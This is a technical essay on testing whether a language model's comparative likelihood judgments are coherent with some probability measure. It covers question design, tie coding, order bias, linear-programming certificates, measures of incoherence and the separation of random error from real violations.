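The same set of atoms can be described in different words, and people's judgments of an event depend on the description. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In their theory, listing the parts of a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and listing the parts of the alternative lowers it. For example, "homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger" describes the same event as "homicide", but it tends to seem more likely. The theory also covers judgments that only rank events, so asking for comparisons instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem.

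Brenner and Koehler call a description that lists its components an explicit disjunction and one that does not an implicit disjunction. A test built on ranges can easily mix the two. With temperatures, "74 to 79, or 80 to 85" shortens to "74 to 85", but "74 to 79, or 86 to 91" has no short form. A tester who merges neighbouring ranges wherever possible therefore describes some unions with a single range and others with a list. If models share the human tendency to judge explicit disjunctions more probable, the listed unions will gain plausibility from their wording alone. It is better to list every atom of every event in one fixed format.

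Uniform lists make unions comparable with one another, but may not make them comparable with single atoms. Support theory assumes that a listed union has no more support than the total for its parts when people judge them separately. The averaging that Carlson and Yates describe would also weaken unions. A tester who found such effects in a model could not simply correct for them, because they are part of how the model judges.

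The ambiguity of "or" is less of a problem than it might seem. Jhang wrote "B or A (or both)" to rule out the reading "one but not both". For atoms, the two readings describe the same event, because atoms exclude each other. Carlson and Yates also found that this misreading did not explain people's errors.

Filbry and colleagues include *extensionality*, the requirement that two descriptions of the same event get the same probability, among their tests of coherence. They tested it with stated probabilities. For comparisons, there are two ways to check it:

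- Ask the model to compare an event with itself under two descriptions, such as "74 to 85" and "74 to 79, or 80 to 85". The only acceptable answer is a tie. Ranking one above the other is a certificate of length one, since every atom occurs once on each side.
- Ask the same pair of events in two wordings, many times each. Some answers will differ by chance, so the tester should compare the rate of disagreement between wordings with the rate between repetitions of a single wording. A clear excess means that the wording itself changes the judgment.

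If a model fails these checks, its answers to the two wordings should not be pooled. The answers to each wording might fit a probability even if no single probability fits both sets. The pooled answers would then fail the test, but the result would not show that the wording was responsible.

### "Likely", "plausible" and "confident"

The conditions in the last section apply to judgments of how likely events are, so "more likely" is the natural phrase. "Plausible" can also mean typical or easy to believe. A detailed story may seem more plausible than any single claim in it, although it cannot be more likely. "Confident" changes the subject if it refers to the model's own answers, since a model can be very confident in its answer to a question about a rare event.

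The form of the question may matter more than the choice of adjective. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested small models on pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Replacing "is plausible" with "makes sense" or "is likely" left their overall results unchanged. But a chat-tuned version of Mistral identified the more plausible sentence 84% of the time when asked which of the two was more plausible, and only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when the prompt defined plausibility and asked about one sentence. Two other models did no better than chance with any of the prompts. Current models are far more capable, but these results are a good reason to pilot the exact question on each model.

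Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to place eleven probability expressions on a scale from 0 to 100. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, but "possible" varied most, averaging about 51, against 37 for people. A test should therefore avoid asking which event is "more possible". The models also didn't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites, since the two averages added up to about 96 rather than 100. Some pairs are therefore worth asking again with "less likely", to see whether the answers reverse.

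### Two experiments with pairwise questions

Two studies from 2025 asked models for comparisons related to likelihood. Neither included unions of events, so neither could test additivity, but both show what happens when models make comparisons instead of giving numbers.

Shrivastava and colleagues had models compare their confidence in pairs of their own answers. They drew 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice sets and paired each question with up to 15 others at random. Each prompt showed two questions with the model's answers, and the model could not declare a tie. The researchers judged the resulting confidence scores by the model's accuracy on the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cut-off. The table gives the improvement in percentage points over two ways of asking for numbers.

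| Model | Gain over one stated score | Gain over combining several sampled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Llama's gain over the sampled scores kept growing with more comparisons, from 2.2 points with 5 per question to 4.9 with 15, while GPT-4o stopped improving after 10. When GPT-4o had to choose the harder question without seeing its answers, its result fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. Two of a model's judgments are therefore comparable only if it has the same information for both.

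This design suits scoring but not testing consistency. Comparing each question with 15 others chosen at random covers at most 12% of the 31,125 possible pairs in a set, so many cycles would go undetected.

Wang and colleagues got a less favourable result. They gave two reasoning models pairs of short passages, each with a premise and a hypothesis, and asked which hypothesis was more likely given its premise. They kept only passages whose premise neither established nor ruled out the hypothesis. In about 76% of comparisons, the models picked the hypothesis that people had rated more probable. Scores computed from the comparisons correlated with human ratings at 0.64 for one model and 0.70 for the other. When the same models were asked directly for a probability, their answers correlated with human ratings at 0.69 and 0.74.

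Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of comparing unrelated passages. They add that a model needs about as much reasoning to compare two passages as to score them, so comparisons lack the advantage they are thought to have for people. A test of representability avoids the first problem because all its events concern the same quantity or contest. The result still weakens any general claim that comparing is easier for models than giving numbers. Both studies also measured accuracy, which a method can improve without making the answers more consistent.

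### Which answers to allow

Many pairwise studies force a choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) required one for every possible pair of items in its datasets. Forcing a choice gives a complete ranking but makes the model break every tie, and the five-atom violation comes from broken ties.

Models may break ties systematically. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the option "uncertain" from a question about preferences and found that almost all the uncertain answers became "yes". When the stated preferences left two bundles of items unranked, models asked to choose a bundle tended to follow a lexicographic rule, which compares the best items first and the other items only if those match.

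How a model breaks ties affects the result. A model that settles ties by a fixed priority among the atoms in effect adds a tiny amount to each atom's weight, so its answers still fit a probability. A model that always chooses the first option in a tie can produce the full five-atom violation if the tester happens to put the left-hand event of each critical pair first. Either result would be weak evidence of how the model judges likelihood.

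A model may rarely choose a tie even when ties are allowed. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had a model judge 7,000 pairs of answers for quality. When the model scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, but when it compared the two answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. People do choose ties, mostly when the options are close. In votes on pairs of chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% among the closest pairs. The estimated margins changed depending on whether ties were dropped, split between the two sides or counted against one of them.

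The way a tester records ties can determine whether any probability fits a model's judgments. Wang and colleagues told their models to answer "None" if two likelihoods were "sufficiently close or indistinguishable", and counted a pair as a draw if the answer changed with the order of presentation. This is reasonable for producing scores, but it would create false contradictions here. Suppose a model gives dry, rain and snow probabilities of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. It might be unable to separate dry from rain or rain from snow, yet rank dry above snow. If the tester records the first two comparisons as ties, no probability fits all three judgments, because the ties imply that dry and snow are equally likely.

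The model needs four possible answers: the first event, the second event, exactly equal, and no judgment. The tester should record a tie only if the model repeatedly chooses "equal", and should treat unstable answers and refusals as missing. Andrews and Sarkar repeated any query that the model refused or that failed for technical reasons. That makes sense when the analysis needs a number for every event, but in a comparative test, repeating a question until the model gives a comparison would hide the cases where it made no judgment.

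### Order, labels and separate sessions

Models can favour an option because of its position or label, regardless of what it describes. Presenting each pair in both orders is the minimum precaution. Random letter codes are safer than labels such as "A" and "B", which may carry associations. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* used both orders, four wordings and random labels. Taking M samples for each combination of wording and order gives 8M questions per pair.

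A tester also has to decide whether to show the model one question at a time. Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities both in separate chats and in a single chat. Separate chats test whether answers given independently could fit one probability distribution, while a single chat tests the weaker claim that the model stays consistent within a conversation. Jhang notes that the logical constraint is visible in a joint prompt. A model that sees "snow" and "rain or snow" side by side can make its answers consistent. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's stated probabilities became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 events at once.

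Separate sessions should therefore be the main test, with a joint version as a useful addition. Everything except the two events should stay the same across sessions, including the background information and the date from which the model forecasts. Andrews also recommends giving the model one role for a whole batch of questions, because there is no clear reason why answers given in different roles should agree.

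### Reasoning and token probabilities

Asking a model to reason before it answers does not always help. When Shrivastava and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its choice, its result fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%. The model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both options. Petridis and colleagues found that asking for explanations made each model's numbers more stable but increased disagreement between models.

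When a model reasons before comparing two events, it may assign a number to each atom, add up the numbers and compare the totals. This is a legitimate way to answer, but the result of a representability test then depends partly on the model's arithmetic and on whether it arrives at the same numbers in each session. A tester can run the test with reasoning on and off, report the two results separately and, where possible, keep the reasoning text.

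Instead of prompting the model for a judgment, researchers can compare the token probabilities it assigns to descriptions of two events and treat the event with the more probable description as the likelier one. Kauf and colleagues found this more reliable than prompting for most of the small models they tested. But Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions under which every model they tested did worse than chance because it tended to give impossible sentences a higher probability than merely unlikely ones. In one example, the impossible sentence has a brake giving a car a parking ticket, and the unlikely one has an explorer doing so.

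Unions make the method unusable here. A text can never be more probable than its opening words, so the union "it will rain or snow" would come out below "it will rain" because it is longer.

The token probability of the *answer* is more useful. If a model replies with only a label, the probability of each label shows how often it would give that reply, so one call replaces many samples. Not every provider reveals these probabilities. If the model reasons before answering, the label probabilities apply only to the reasoning it produced in that call, so a tester still needs repeated samples.

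### A specimen protocol for five atoms

This protocol combines the choices for one quantity, the highest temperature at Boston's Logan Airport on 15 July 2027, in whole degrees Fahrenheit. The rough probabilities assume a bell curve with a mean of 82°F and a standard deviation of 8°F, and serve only to place the boundaries.

| Atom | Range (°F) | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 to 85 | 29.2% |
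| 2 | 74 to 79 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 86 to 91 | 21.3% |
| 4 | 73 or below | 14.4% |
| 5 | 92 or above | 11.8% |

These figures are close to the weights 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3, so the two events in each of the four critical pairs are within about three percentage points of each other.

Researchers can pilot the boundaries by asking the model to compare each of the four critical pairs several times in both orders. If the model always picks the same event in a pair, they can try moving a boundary. A one-degree move can shift about five percentage points from one range to the next, so a more finely measured quantity, such as a share price, allows smaller adjustments. Researchers should choose boundaries only by how close the comparisons are, never by whether the answers conflict, and discard the pilot answers.

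The second step is to write down the questions, the number of repetitions, the coding rule and the standard for missing comparisons before the main run. Jhang published such a plan before collecting the main data.

**3. Prepare the questions.**

| Questions | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| All disjoint pairs | 90 | Whether any probability fits |
| Disjoint pairs with one unused range added to both events | 30 | Quasi-additivity |
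| One range against the same range plus another | 20 | Whether a part outranks the whole |
| Disjoint pairs asked with "less likely" | 20 | Wording |
| Unions of neighbouring ranges, listed against merged | 9 | Two descriptions of one event |
| The four critical pairs on a wheel with 28 slots | 4 | Understanding of the task |

The experimenter draws the 30 pairs at random from the 75 disjoint pairs that leave a range unused, and the 20 "less likely" pairs from all 90.

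**4. Ask each question in a new session.** Turn off web search and other tools. List the ranges from coldest to hottest, and draw new letter codes each time. For the pair {2, 4} and {1, 5}, the prompt could read:

> You are a weather forecaster. It is 1 March 2027. Consider the highest temperature at Logan Airport, Boston, on 15 July 2027, in whole degrees Fahrenheit. Assume that the National Weather Service reports a figure for that day.
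>
> Event KV happens if the figure is in any range on this list: 73 or below; 74 to 79.
>
> Event TR happens if the figure is in any range on this list: 80 to 85; 92 or above.
>
> Which event is more likely? Reply with one word only: KV, TR, EQUAL if they are exactly equally likely, or NONE if you have no judgment either way.

**5. Repetition.** The experimenter asks each of the 173 questions ten times in each order, which takes 3,460 sessions. The experimenter shuffles the sessions so that a change in the provider's service does not affect one group of questions more than another, and runs the whole set once with reasoning off and once with it on, if the model allows both. The experimenter repeats a session only after a technical failure or an unreadable reply.

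**6. Coding the answers.** A pair has a strict judgment if the same event wins at least eight times out of ten in each order, and a tie if the model answers EQUAL at least eight times out of ten in each order. Every other pair has no judgment. A model that picked either event with equal probability each time would produce a strict judgment on about 0.6% of pairs.

**7. The controls come before the test for a fit.** If the model fails on the wheel, the instructions need work. If it ranks a listed union above the merged description of the same event, or if asking which event is "less likely" does not reverse its answers, the wording affects its judgments. The analysis starts with the 90 disjoint pairs alone, then adds the overlapping and nested pairs. The individual replies are worth keeping along with the coded judgments, because the coding rule removes unstable answers, which are most common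 among the near-ties that C₄ depends on.

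## Computing whether any probability fits the answers

After coding the replies, the tester has a list of strict judgments, ties and gaps. Each strict judgment is a linear inequality in the atoms' probabilities, and each tie is a linear equation, so the tester can use a linear program to check whether any probability measure satisfies them all. With five atoms and a few hundred judgments, the check takes less than a second on an ordinary computer.

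### The linear program

The unknowns are the atoms' probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, and a margin *e*. The program makes *e* as large as possible under four conditions:

- p(A) − p(B) ≥ *e* for every strict judgment "A over B"
- p(A) = p(B) for every tie
- pᵢ ≥ 0 for every atom
- p₁ + … + pₙ = 1

A pair without a judgment adds no condition. The program needs the margin *e* because linear programs handle only inequalities that allow equality. Without it, a solver could satisfy "dry over rain" by giving both the same probability. If the list has no strict judgments, *e* has no upper limit, but adding the judgment "the certain event over the empty event" caps it at 1.

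For the Boston ranking in the first section, the program gives dry 4/9, rain 3/9 and snow 2/9, with a margin of 1/9. That is the gap for dry over rain, for rain over snow, and for "rain or snow" over dry. Every other measure has a smaller minimum gap.

| Largest margin | What it means |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | The judgments are representable, and the solution is a measure that fits them |
| Exactly 0 | The judgments are almost representable |
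| Below 0 | Every measure that respects the ties reverses at least one strict judgment |
| No solution | The ties contradict one another |

The last case arises, for example, if a model judges each of dry, rain and snow exactly as likely as its complement. Each atom would then need a probability of 1/2, so the total would be 3/2 instead of 1.

### From a failure to a certificate

Every linear program has a dual, whose unknowns are weights on the conditions of the original, in this case the judgments. Strict judgments get non-negative weights that add up to 1, and ties can have weights of either sign, because a tie can count in either direction. Each atom's total is the sum of the weights of the judgments that have it on the "more likely" side, minus the sum of the weights of those that have it on the "less likely" side. Solving the dual means finding the weights that make the largest atom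 total as small as possible.

For any choice of weights, the margin *e* cannot exceed the largest atom total. This follows from the weighted sum of the judgments' gaps, p(A) − p(B). Since the strict weights add up to 1 and the ties contribute nothing, the sum is a weighted average of the strict gaps, so it is at least *e*. It is also an average of the atom totals, weighted by the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, so it cannot exceed the largest total. The duality theorem guarantees that the best weights make the largest total equal the largest possible margin.

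If the largest margin is zero or negative, the best weights are a certificate that no probability fits the answers, because no atom has more weight on the "more likely" side than on the "less likely" side. If the weights are fractions, multiplying them by a common denominator gives whole numbers.

Results of this form are called theorems of the alternative. In each, either a system of inequalities has a solution or a specific combination of the inequalities is contradictory. The best known is Farkas's lemma, which deals with weak inequalities, meaning those that allow equality. Hess and Levine (2024) use it in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* to prove the corresponding theorem for stated probabilities. Motzkin's version covers mixtures of strict inequalities, weak inequalities and equations, as a list of judgments with ties requires.

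Judging "snow" more likely than "rain or snow" is a contradiction only because of the conditions pᵢ ≥ 0. Without them, a rain probability of −0.1 would satisfy that judgment. The dual also has a weight for each of these conditions, equal to the number of times the tester would have to add "this atom is at least as likely as nothing" to balance the list.

Regoli's *Comparative Probability Orderings* (1998) states that, for a finite list of events, adding such judgments and then ruling out exact balance is equivalent to ruling out the certificates defined earlier.

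When the ties alone are contradictory, the certificate must also include the judgment that the certain event is more likely than the empty one. In the example with three ties, each atom occurs once on one side and twice on the other. Adding the certain event, which contains every atom, to the side with fewer occurrences makes the counts equal.

The certificate that a solver returns is not always the shortest. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, ends at a corner of the set of possible weights, and a corner uses at most as many judgments as there are atoms. So with five atoms, the certificate has at most five judgments, even if the tester asked about hundreds of pairs. To classify failures by length, as in the section on conditions, a tester can first search for single judgments, conflicting pairs and cycles, then use the linear program for whatever remains.

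### The five-atom counterexample

Suppose a model's answers follow the five-atom ranking that no probability fits, and the tester enters all 90 disjoint pairs. The largest margin is 0. The probabilities 8/28, 7/28, 6/28, 4/28 and 3/28 achieve it, because they tie the four critical pairs and agree with the other 86 judgments. The dual solution gives each critical judgment a weight of 1/4 and every other judgment 0. Multiplying by 4 gives a certificate with weights of 1. The table shows the sum, which Conder and Slinko also write as four vectors that add to zero.

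| Judgment | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 | Atom 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} over {2, 4, 5} | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| {2, 4} over {1, 5} | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| {2, 5} over {3, 4} | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| {4, 5} over {2} | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solver may return different probabilities, because other measures also reach a margin of 0. All of them tie the same four pairs, which makes the probability of atom 2 exactly 25%, but atom 1 can have any probability from 25% to 30%. The certificate does not vary, apart from scaling, because every contradictory combination of the 90 judgments is a multiple of it.

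Now reverse the last judgment, so that {2} ranks above {4, 5}. The largest margin rises to 1/75, and the solution is 22/75, 20/75, 16/75, 10/75 and 7/75. The dual weights prove that no measure does better. Written as whole numbers, they are:

- 23 for {1, 3} over {2, 4, 5}
- 20 for {4, 5} over {3}
- 14 for {2, 4} over {1, 5}
- 10 for {2, 5} over {3, 4}
- 8 for {3, 5} over {1}

In this list of 75 judgments, every atom appears one more time on the "more likely" side than on the other. The 75 gaps therefore add up to p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅, which is 1, so the smallest gap is at most 1/75. The weights also show which answers most restrict the fit.

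Most software works with rounded decimals, so it may report a margin of 0.000000001 when the true value is 0. Such a number can't reliably distinguish a pass from a failure, so it is safer to convert the solution to whole numbers and check it exactly. To check a pass, the tester adds up each event's weights and confirms every comparison. To check a failure, the tester counts how often each atom occurs on the two sides of the certificate.

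### What a pass yields

A pass shows that at least one probability measure fits the answers, but usually many do. For example, (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.49, 0.48, 0.03) both fit the Boston ranking. The program returns 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 because that measure is furthest from a tie. The comparisons give no reason to think it describes the model's beliefs better than the other measures that fit.

A tester should therefore report a range for each atom. This takes two more linear programs per atom, one to minimise its probability and one to maximise it, with every strict judgment p(A) > p(B) relaxed to p(A) ≥ p(B). For the Boston ranking, these programs give the same ranges as before for dry and snow, and a range of 1/4 to 1/2 for rain. The end points do not fit the ranking, because they give equal probability to events that the model ranked one above the other.

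Each bound has its own short proof. Regoli describes the lower bound as the highest price that the judgments alone justify paying for a bet on the event. In the dry-day example, each judgment can be treated as a bet that pays 1 if its first event happens and costs 1 if its second does. One third of the "dry over rain" bet plus one third of the "dry over snow" bet pays 2/3 on a dry day and loses 1/3 on any other. This is the same as a bet that costs 1/3 and pays 1 on a dry day, so anyone who accepts both judgments should regard 1/3 as a favourable price for that bet.

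With five atoms and a complete ranking, the ranges are much narrower. These are the figures for the representable ranking above, in which {2} ranks above {4, 5}.

| Atom | Lowest | With the largest margin | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 29.3% | 30.4% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 9.3% | 12.5% |

A reader cannot choose a value from each row independently, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and fit the ranking together. The measures that fit form a convex region determined by its corners. The Boston region is a triangle with corners at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so if the probability of a dry day is close to 1/3, the probabilities of rain and snow must be too. Erreygers and Miranda give a graphical method for bounding the corners of such regions and, in some cases, finding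 them exactly.

The comparisons determine a single measure only in special cases. Regoli quotes Fishburn's criterion for measures that give every atom a positive probability. With *n* atoms, the measure is unique exactly when the judgments include *n* − 1 ties between disjoint events, none of whose equations follows from the others. On the control wheel with 28 slots, a model's judgments don't meet this criterion even if it correctly reports all four ties, because one of the four equations follows from the other three.

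Wide ranges are a sign that the test was weak. A model that answered NONE to every question would pass, and every atom's range would be 0 to 1. Reporting the ranges alongside the word "representable" therefore helps readers judge how much a pass means.

The same method works for any pair the model has not judged. The tester finds the minimum and maximum of p(A) − p(B) over the fitting measures. If both are positive, the other answers already imply that A is more likely. A tester can therefore hold back some pairs, predict the model's answers from the rest, and then ask about them. The tester can also use the method to apply the stricter standard for incomplete judgments. If a model gives the first three judgments of the five-atom example but not the fourth, the minimum of p({2}) − p({4, 5}) is at least zero, so the three judgments imply a comparison the model has not made, that {2} is at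 least as likely as {4, 5}.

### Measuring how badly the answers fail

One simple measure of failure is the smallest number of judgments the tester would have to remove to make the rest representable, but this number can be hard to compute. Suppose a test compares only single atoms and has no ties. Then its judgments fit a probability exactly when they contain no cycle, so the task is to break every cycle by removing as few judgments as possible. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

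For the 90 judgments of a five-atom test, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. The tester can add a variable for each judgment, set to 1 if the judgment is kept and 0 if it is dropped, and give the problem to an integer programming solver, which handles unknowns that must be whole numbers. Certificates also give a quick lower limit on how many judgments must be dropped. If there are three certificates and no two of them share a judgment, the limit is at least three.

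This count depends on which questions the tester asks. In the full ranking of 32 events, {4, 5} over {2} appears four times, because atoms 1 and 3 can be added to both sides, separately or together. The judgment {1, 3} over {2, 4, 5} appears only once, since no atoms are left to add. Removing that single judgment repairs the ranking, whereas repairing it by removing {4, 5} over {2} means removing all four versions. Counting only disjoint pairs avoids counting the same comparison more than once.

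The largest margin, which the program already computes, is a second measure. When it is negative, its size is the amount by which every strict inequality must be relaxed for some probability to satisfy them all. The table compares the two measures on examples from earlier sections.

| Judgments | Largest margin | Fewest to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Five-atom counterexample | 0 | 1 |
| Dry over rain, rain over snow, snow over dry | 0 | 1 |
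| Boston ranking, plus "snow" over "rain or snow" | −1/7 | 1 |
| Each of dry, rain and snow over its complement | −1/3 | 2 |

The two measures capture different information. Removing one judgment repairs both the five-atom counterexample and the Boston ranking with "snow" over "rain or snow", but only the Boston error forces a probability measure to reverse a judgment. The margin does not distinguish one isolated error from many separate errors of the same size. It also depends on the surrounding answers. If "snow" over "rain or snow" were the only judgment, the margin would be 0, because giving rain a probability of zero would tie the two events, but the other Boston judgments rule that out. Margins from tests with different questions are therefore not comparable.

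Andrews discusses a similar measure for consumer choices, the critical cost efficiency index. It measures how much a tester must shrink the budgets in the consistency check before the choices agree with some set of preferences. The index can equal 1, its perfect score, for inconsistent choices if a comparison involves an exact equality. The margin has the same problem if a tester reads zero as "no violation", since almost representable judgments need no relaxation and yet fit no probability. Andrews avoids the problem by drawing prices at random, so that exact equalities almost never occur. Randomizing the questions would not solve it for plausibility comparisons, because the failure at a margin of zero comes from the model's answers, not from a coincidence in the questions.

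### Guaranteed losses from comparisons

The margin can also be interpreted in terms of money. Suppose someone who judges A more likely than B will pay a small fee to swap a one-dollar bet on B for a one-dollar bet on A. An adversary can offer a package of such swaps, one or more for each judgment on a chosen list.

If the person judges each of dry, rain and snow more likely than its complement, the adversary offers three swaps, each exchanging the person's bet on a complement for a bet on the atom. Whatever the weather, the three bets received pay $1 in total, while the three given up would have paid $2. The person loses $1 before any fees, or about 33 cents per swap, which matches the margin of −1/3. With the five-atom counterexample, the four swaps cancel exactly, so the person loses only the fees.

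In general, the adversary can guarantee a profit exactly when the fee is larger than the largest margin. This follows from duality, because the adversary's best weights are the dual weights. The largest margin is positive exactly when some probability measure fits the judgments, so the person is exposed to a certain loss at every fee, however small, if and only if no measure fits. A related theorem covers people whose incomplete judgments call for a set of measures instead of a single one. Their preferred choices are systematically open to being beaten in every outcome exactly when no such set represents their judgments.

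The argument relies on an assumption about behaviour, because ranking A above B does not show how much anyone would pay to exchange the bets. A language model may also rank events one way and bet another. For comparing models, the guaranteed loss adds no information beyond the margin, but it explains why a failure would matter to an agent that acted on its judgments.

Bets on stated probabilities give a different measure. Andrews lets an adversary choose stakes that total at most one unit, buying or selling bets at the model's own prices, to maximise its profit in the worst outcome. This is another linear program, and its solving time grows only polynomially with the number of atoms and events. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two disjoint ranges and 0.8167 to their union. The adversary buys a bet on each range and sells one on the union, gaining 0.0334 per unit staked on each bet, or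 about 1.1% of the total stake, whatever happens.

Hess and Levine instead measure the distance from the stated numbers to the nearest coherent set. The tester chooses a formula for the distance on each event, such as the squared difference, and finds the coherent numbers with the smallest total distance. Under mild conditions, only one set has that total. In the same example, squared differences give 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, so each number moves by about 0.011. In support of this approach, Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues. It shows that if the distance comes from a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for reporting their real opinions, the nearest coherent forecast scores better than the original whatever happens.

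Both methods would count this model as incoherent, although the order of its three numbers is representable. Neither method applies directly to comparisons, which have no distances between them. Andrews favours measures that change gradually with a model's answers, partly because developers could use them in training. A measure based only on comparisons cannot change gradually, because an answer can change from "A" to "B" but not by a small amount. In the five-atom example, reversing one answer reduces the largest margin from 1/75 to 0, so the model fails the test instead of passing.

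### Why fitting scores does not test for a probability

Many studies of pairwise choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often one option beats the other. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A good fit does not show that the answers come from a consistent set of probabilities.

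A Bradley–Terry model can fit judgments that no probability fits, because it gives each event a separate score without using information about which atoms the event contains. Suppose a language model picks dry over rain three times out of four, and "rain or snow" over "dry or snow" equally often. No probability fits these two judgments, but a Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly because it treats the four events as unrelated options. It also fits the five-atom counterexample, where the judgments rank all 32 events in a single order, so scores from 32 down to 1 reproduce every judgment.

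Score fitting can therefore test transitivity at most, and it does not test even that cleanly, because a bad fit may come either from a cycle or from answers that form no cycle but depart from the predicted odds. In the example above, a language model that picks A over C 76% of the time instead of 90% would fit badly even though its order is transitive. To test additivity as well, the tester would have to tie the scores together, for instance by making each event's score the logarithm of the total weight of its atoms. The fit would then have one free number per atom instead of one per event, and the five-atom ranking could no longer fit exactly.

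More elaborate methods infer a whole probability distribution from comparisons. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) assumes that an expert has a belief density, which assigns a relative likelihood to every point in a space of possibilities. It also assumes that the expert chooses between two points by comparing the logarithms of their densities, plus random noise. The method trains a neural network on the chosen and rejected points, then corrects for the noise to recover the density.

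Mikkola and colleagues tried this on a language model by asking Claude 3 Haiku to answer 220 questions comparing possible houses in California, each described by eight features. Their aim was to validate the method, not to analyse the model's beliefs. The recovered distribution resembled real housing data in some respects, such as the spread of incomes and of average room numbers. This resemblance suggests that the comparisons carried information about houses, but it is no evidence that they fit a probability, because the method assumes that they do.

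The noise assumption also makes the result precise. The linear program treats a pair that the model answers the same way 80% of the time like one it always answers the same way, and returns ranges. In the Bradley–Terry version of the method, the frequencies determine ratios. If one house beats another with odds of 3 to 1, its density is three times the other's at a noise level of 1, but nine times at a noise level of 2. Mikkola and colleagues note that recovering the exact density requires the right type and level of noise, and they treat both as known.

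The questions could not have exposed a failure of additivity either. Each of the 220 questions compared two single points, and any positive scores for single points become a density once they are scaled to a total of 1. To detect a failure, a test would have to include unions, such as "a house with these features or those".

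## Telling random error from a real violation

A language model can answer the same question differently in different sessions, and a few stray answers can make a coherent ranking look incoherent. Suppose a model ranks the events on five atoms exactly as some probability measure does, but 5% of its answers go against its own ranking. Asking it about each of the 90 disjoint pairs once will produce 4.5 such errors on average. The chance of no errors is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%.

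One error is usually enough to leave a set of judgments that no probability fits. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* gives the number of "flippable" pairs in a ranking, which can be reversed without changing any other judgment or breaking de Finetti's axioms. With five atoms, there are between five and eight such pairs. Reversing any of the other 82 or more judgments produces a contradiction, so this coherent model has less than a 2% chance of passing even after allowing for harmless errors.

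In practice, errors concentrate on near-ties, where the violations of C₄ also occur. A tester who finds the five-atom pattern in a single run therefore has little reason to think it is a real violation.

### Repeating the question

The simplest way to reduce random error is to ask each question several times, in separate sessions, and keep the majority answer. The table shows how well this works if errors in different sessions are independent.

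| Times asked | Majority wrong, if 5% of answers are errors | All 90 majorities right | Majority wrong, if 40% of answers are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 52% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 90% | 32% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 98% | 29% |

Repeating a comparison seven times almost eliminates errors when the comparison is clear, but barely helps with a near-tie in which the model picks its favoured event only 60% of the time.

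Repetition also doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In their Dutch-book study, Andrews and Sarkar found that repeated answers were mostly identical, so agreement between repetitions can't show that an answer is free of bias.

### Swapping the order

The position of the options often causes repeated mistakes. *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's error rate without knowing the right answers, by asking each question in both orders. The two answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If the error rate is ε in either order, this happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so a model that changes its choice on 9.5% of pairs when the order changes has an error rate of 5%.

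A model that favours one position has two error rates, one for when the event it ranks higher comes first and another for when that event comes second. Separating them requires repeating the question in each order, because asking once in each order produces 9.5% disagreement whether the rates are 5% and 5% or 0% and 9.5%. Li tried this on six models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with texts ranging from strings of invented words to academic abstracts. The two rates were generally similar. But the method assumes the same error rates for every pair, so its estimate will be too low for near-ties and too high for easy comparisons.

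It is better to measure the bias separately for each critical pair. Suppose a model picks {2, 4} over {1, 5} in 90% of sessions when {2, 4} comes first, but in only 40% when it comes second. The average is 65%, and the order of the events changes the rate by 50 percentage points. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of average to correct models that judge text quality. But if the model always picks the first event, the average is 50%, even if the model would otherwise favor one of the events.

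Known ties can also be used to check for bias towards the first option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that is indifferent between two options, and has no such bias, should give each label half of the choice probability. The 28-slot control wheel supplies four exact ties. A tester can ask about them again without offering EQUAL as an answer and see whether the model chooses the first event more than half the time.

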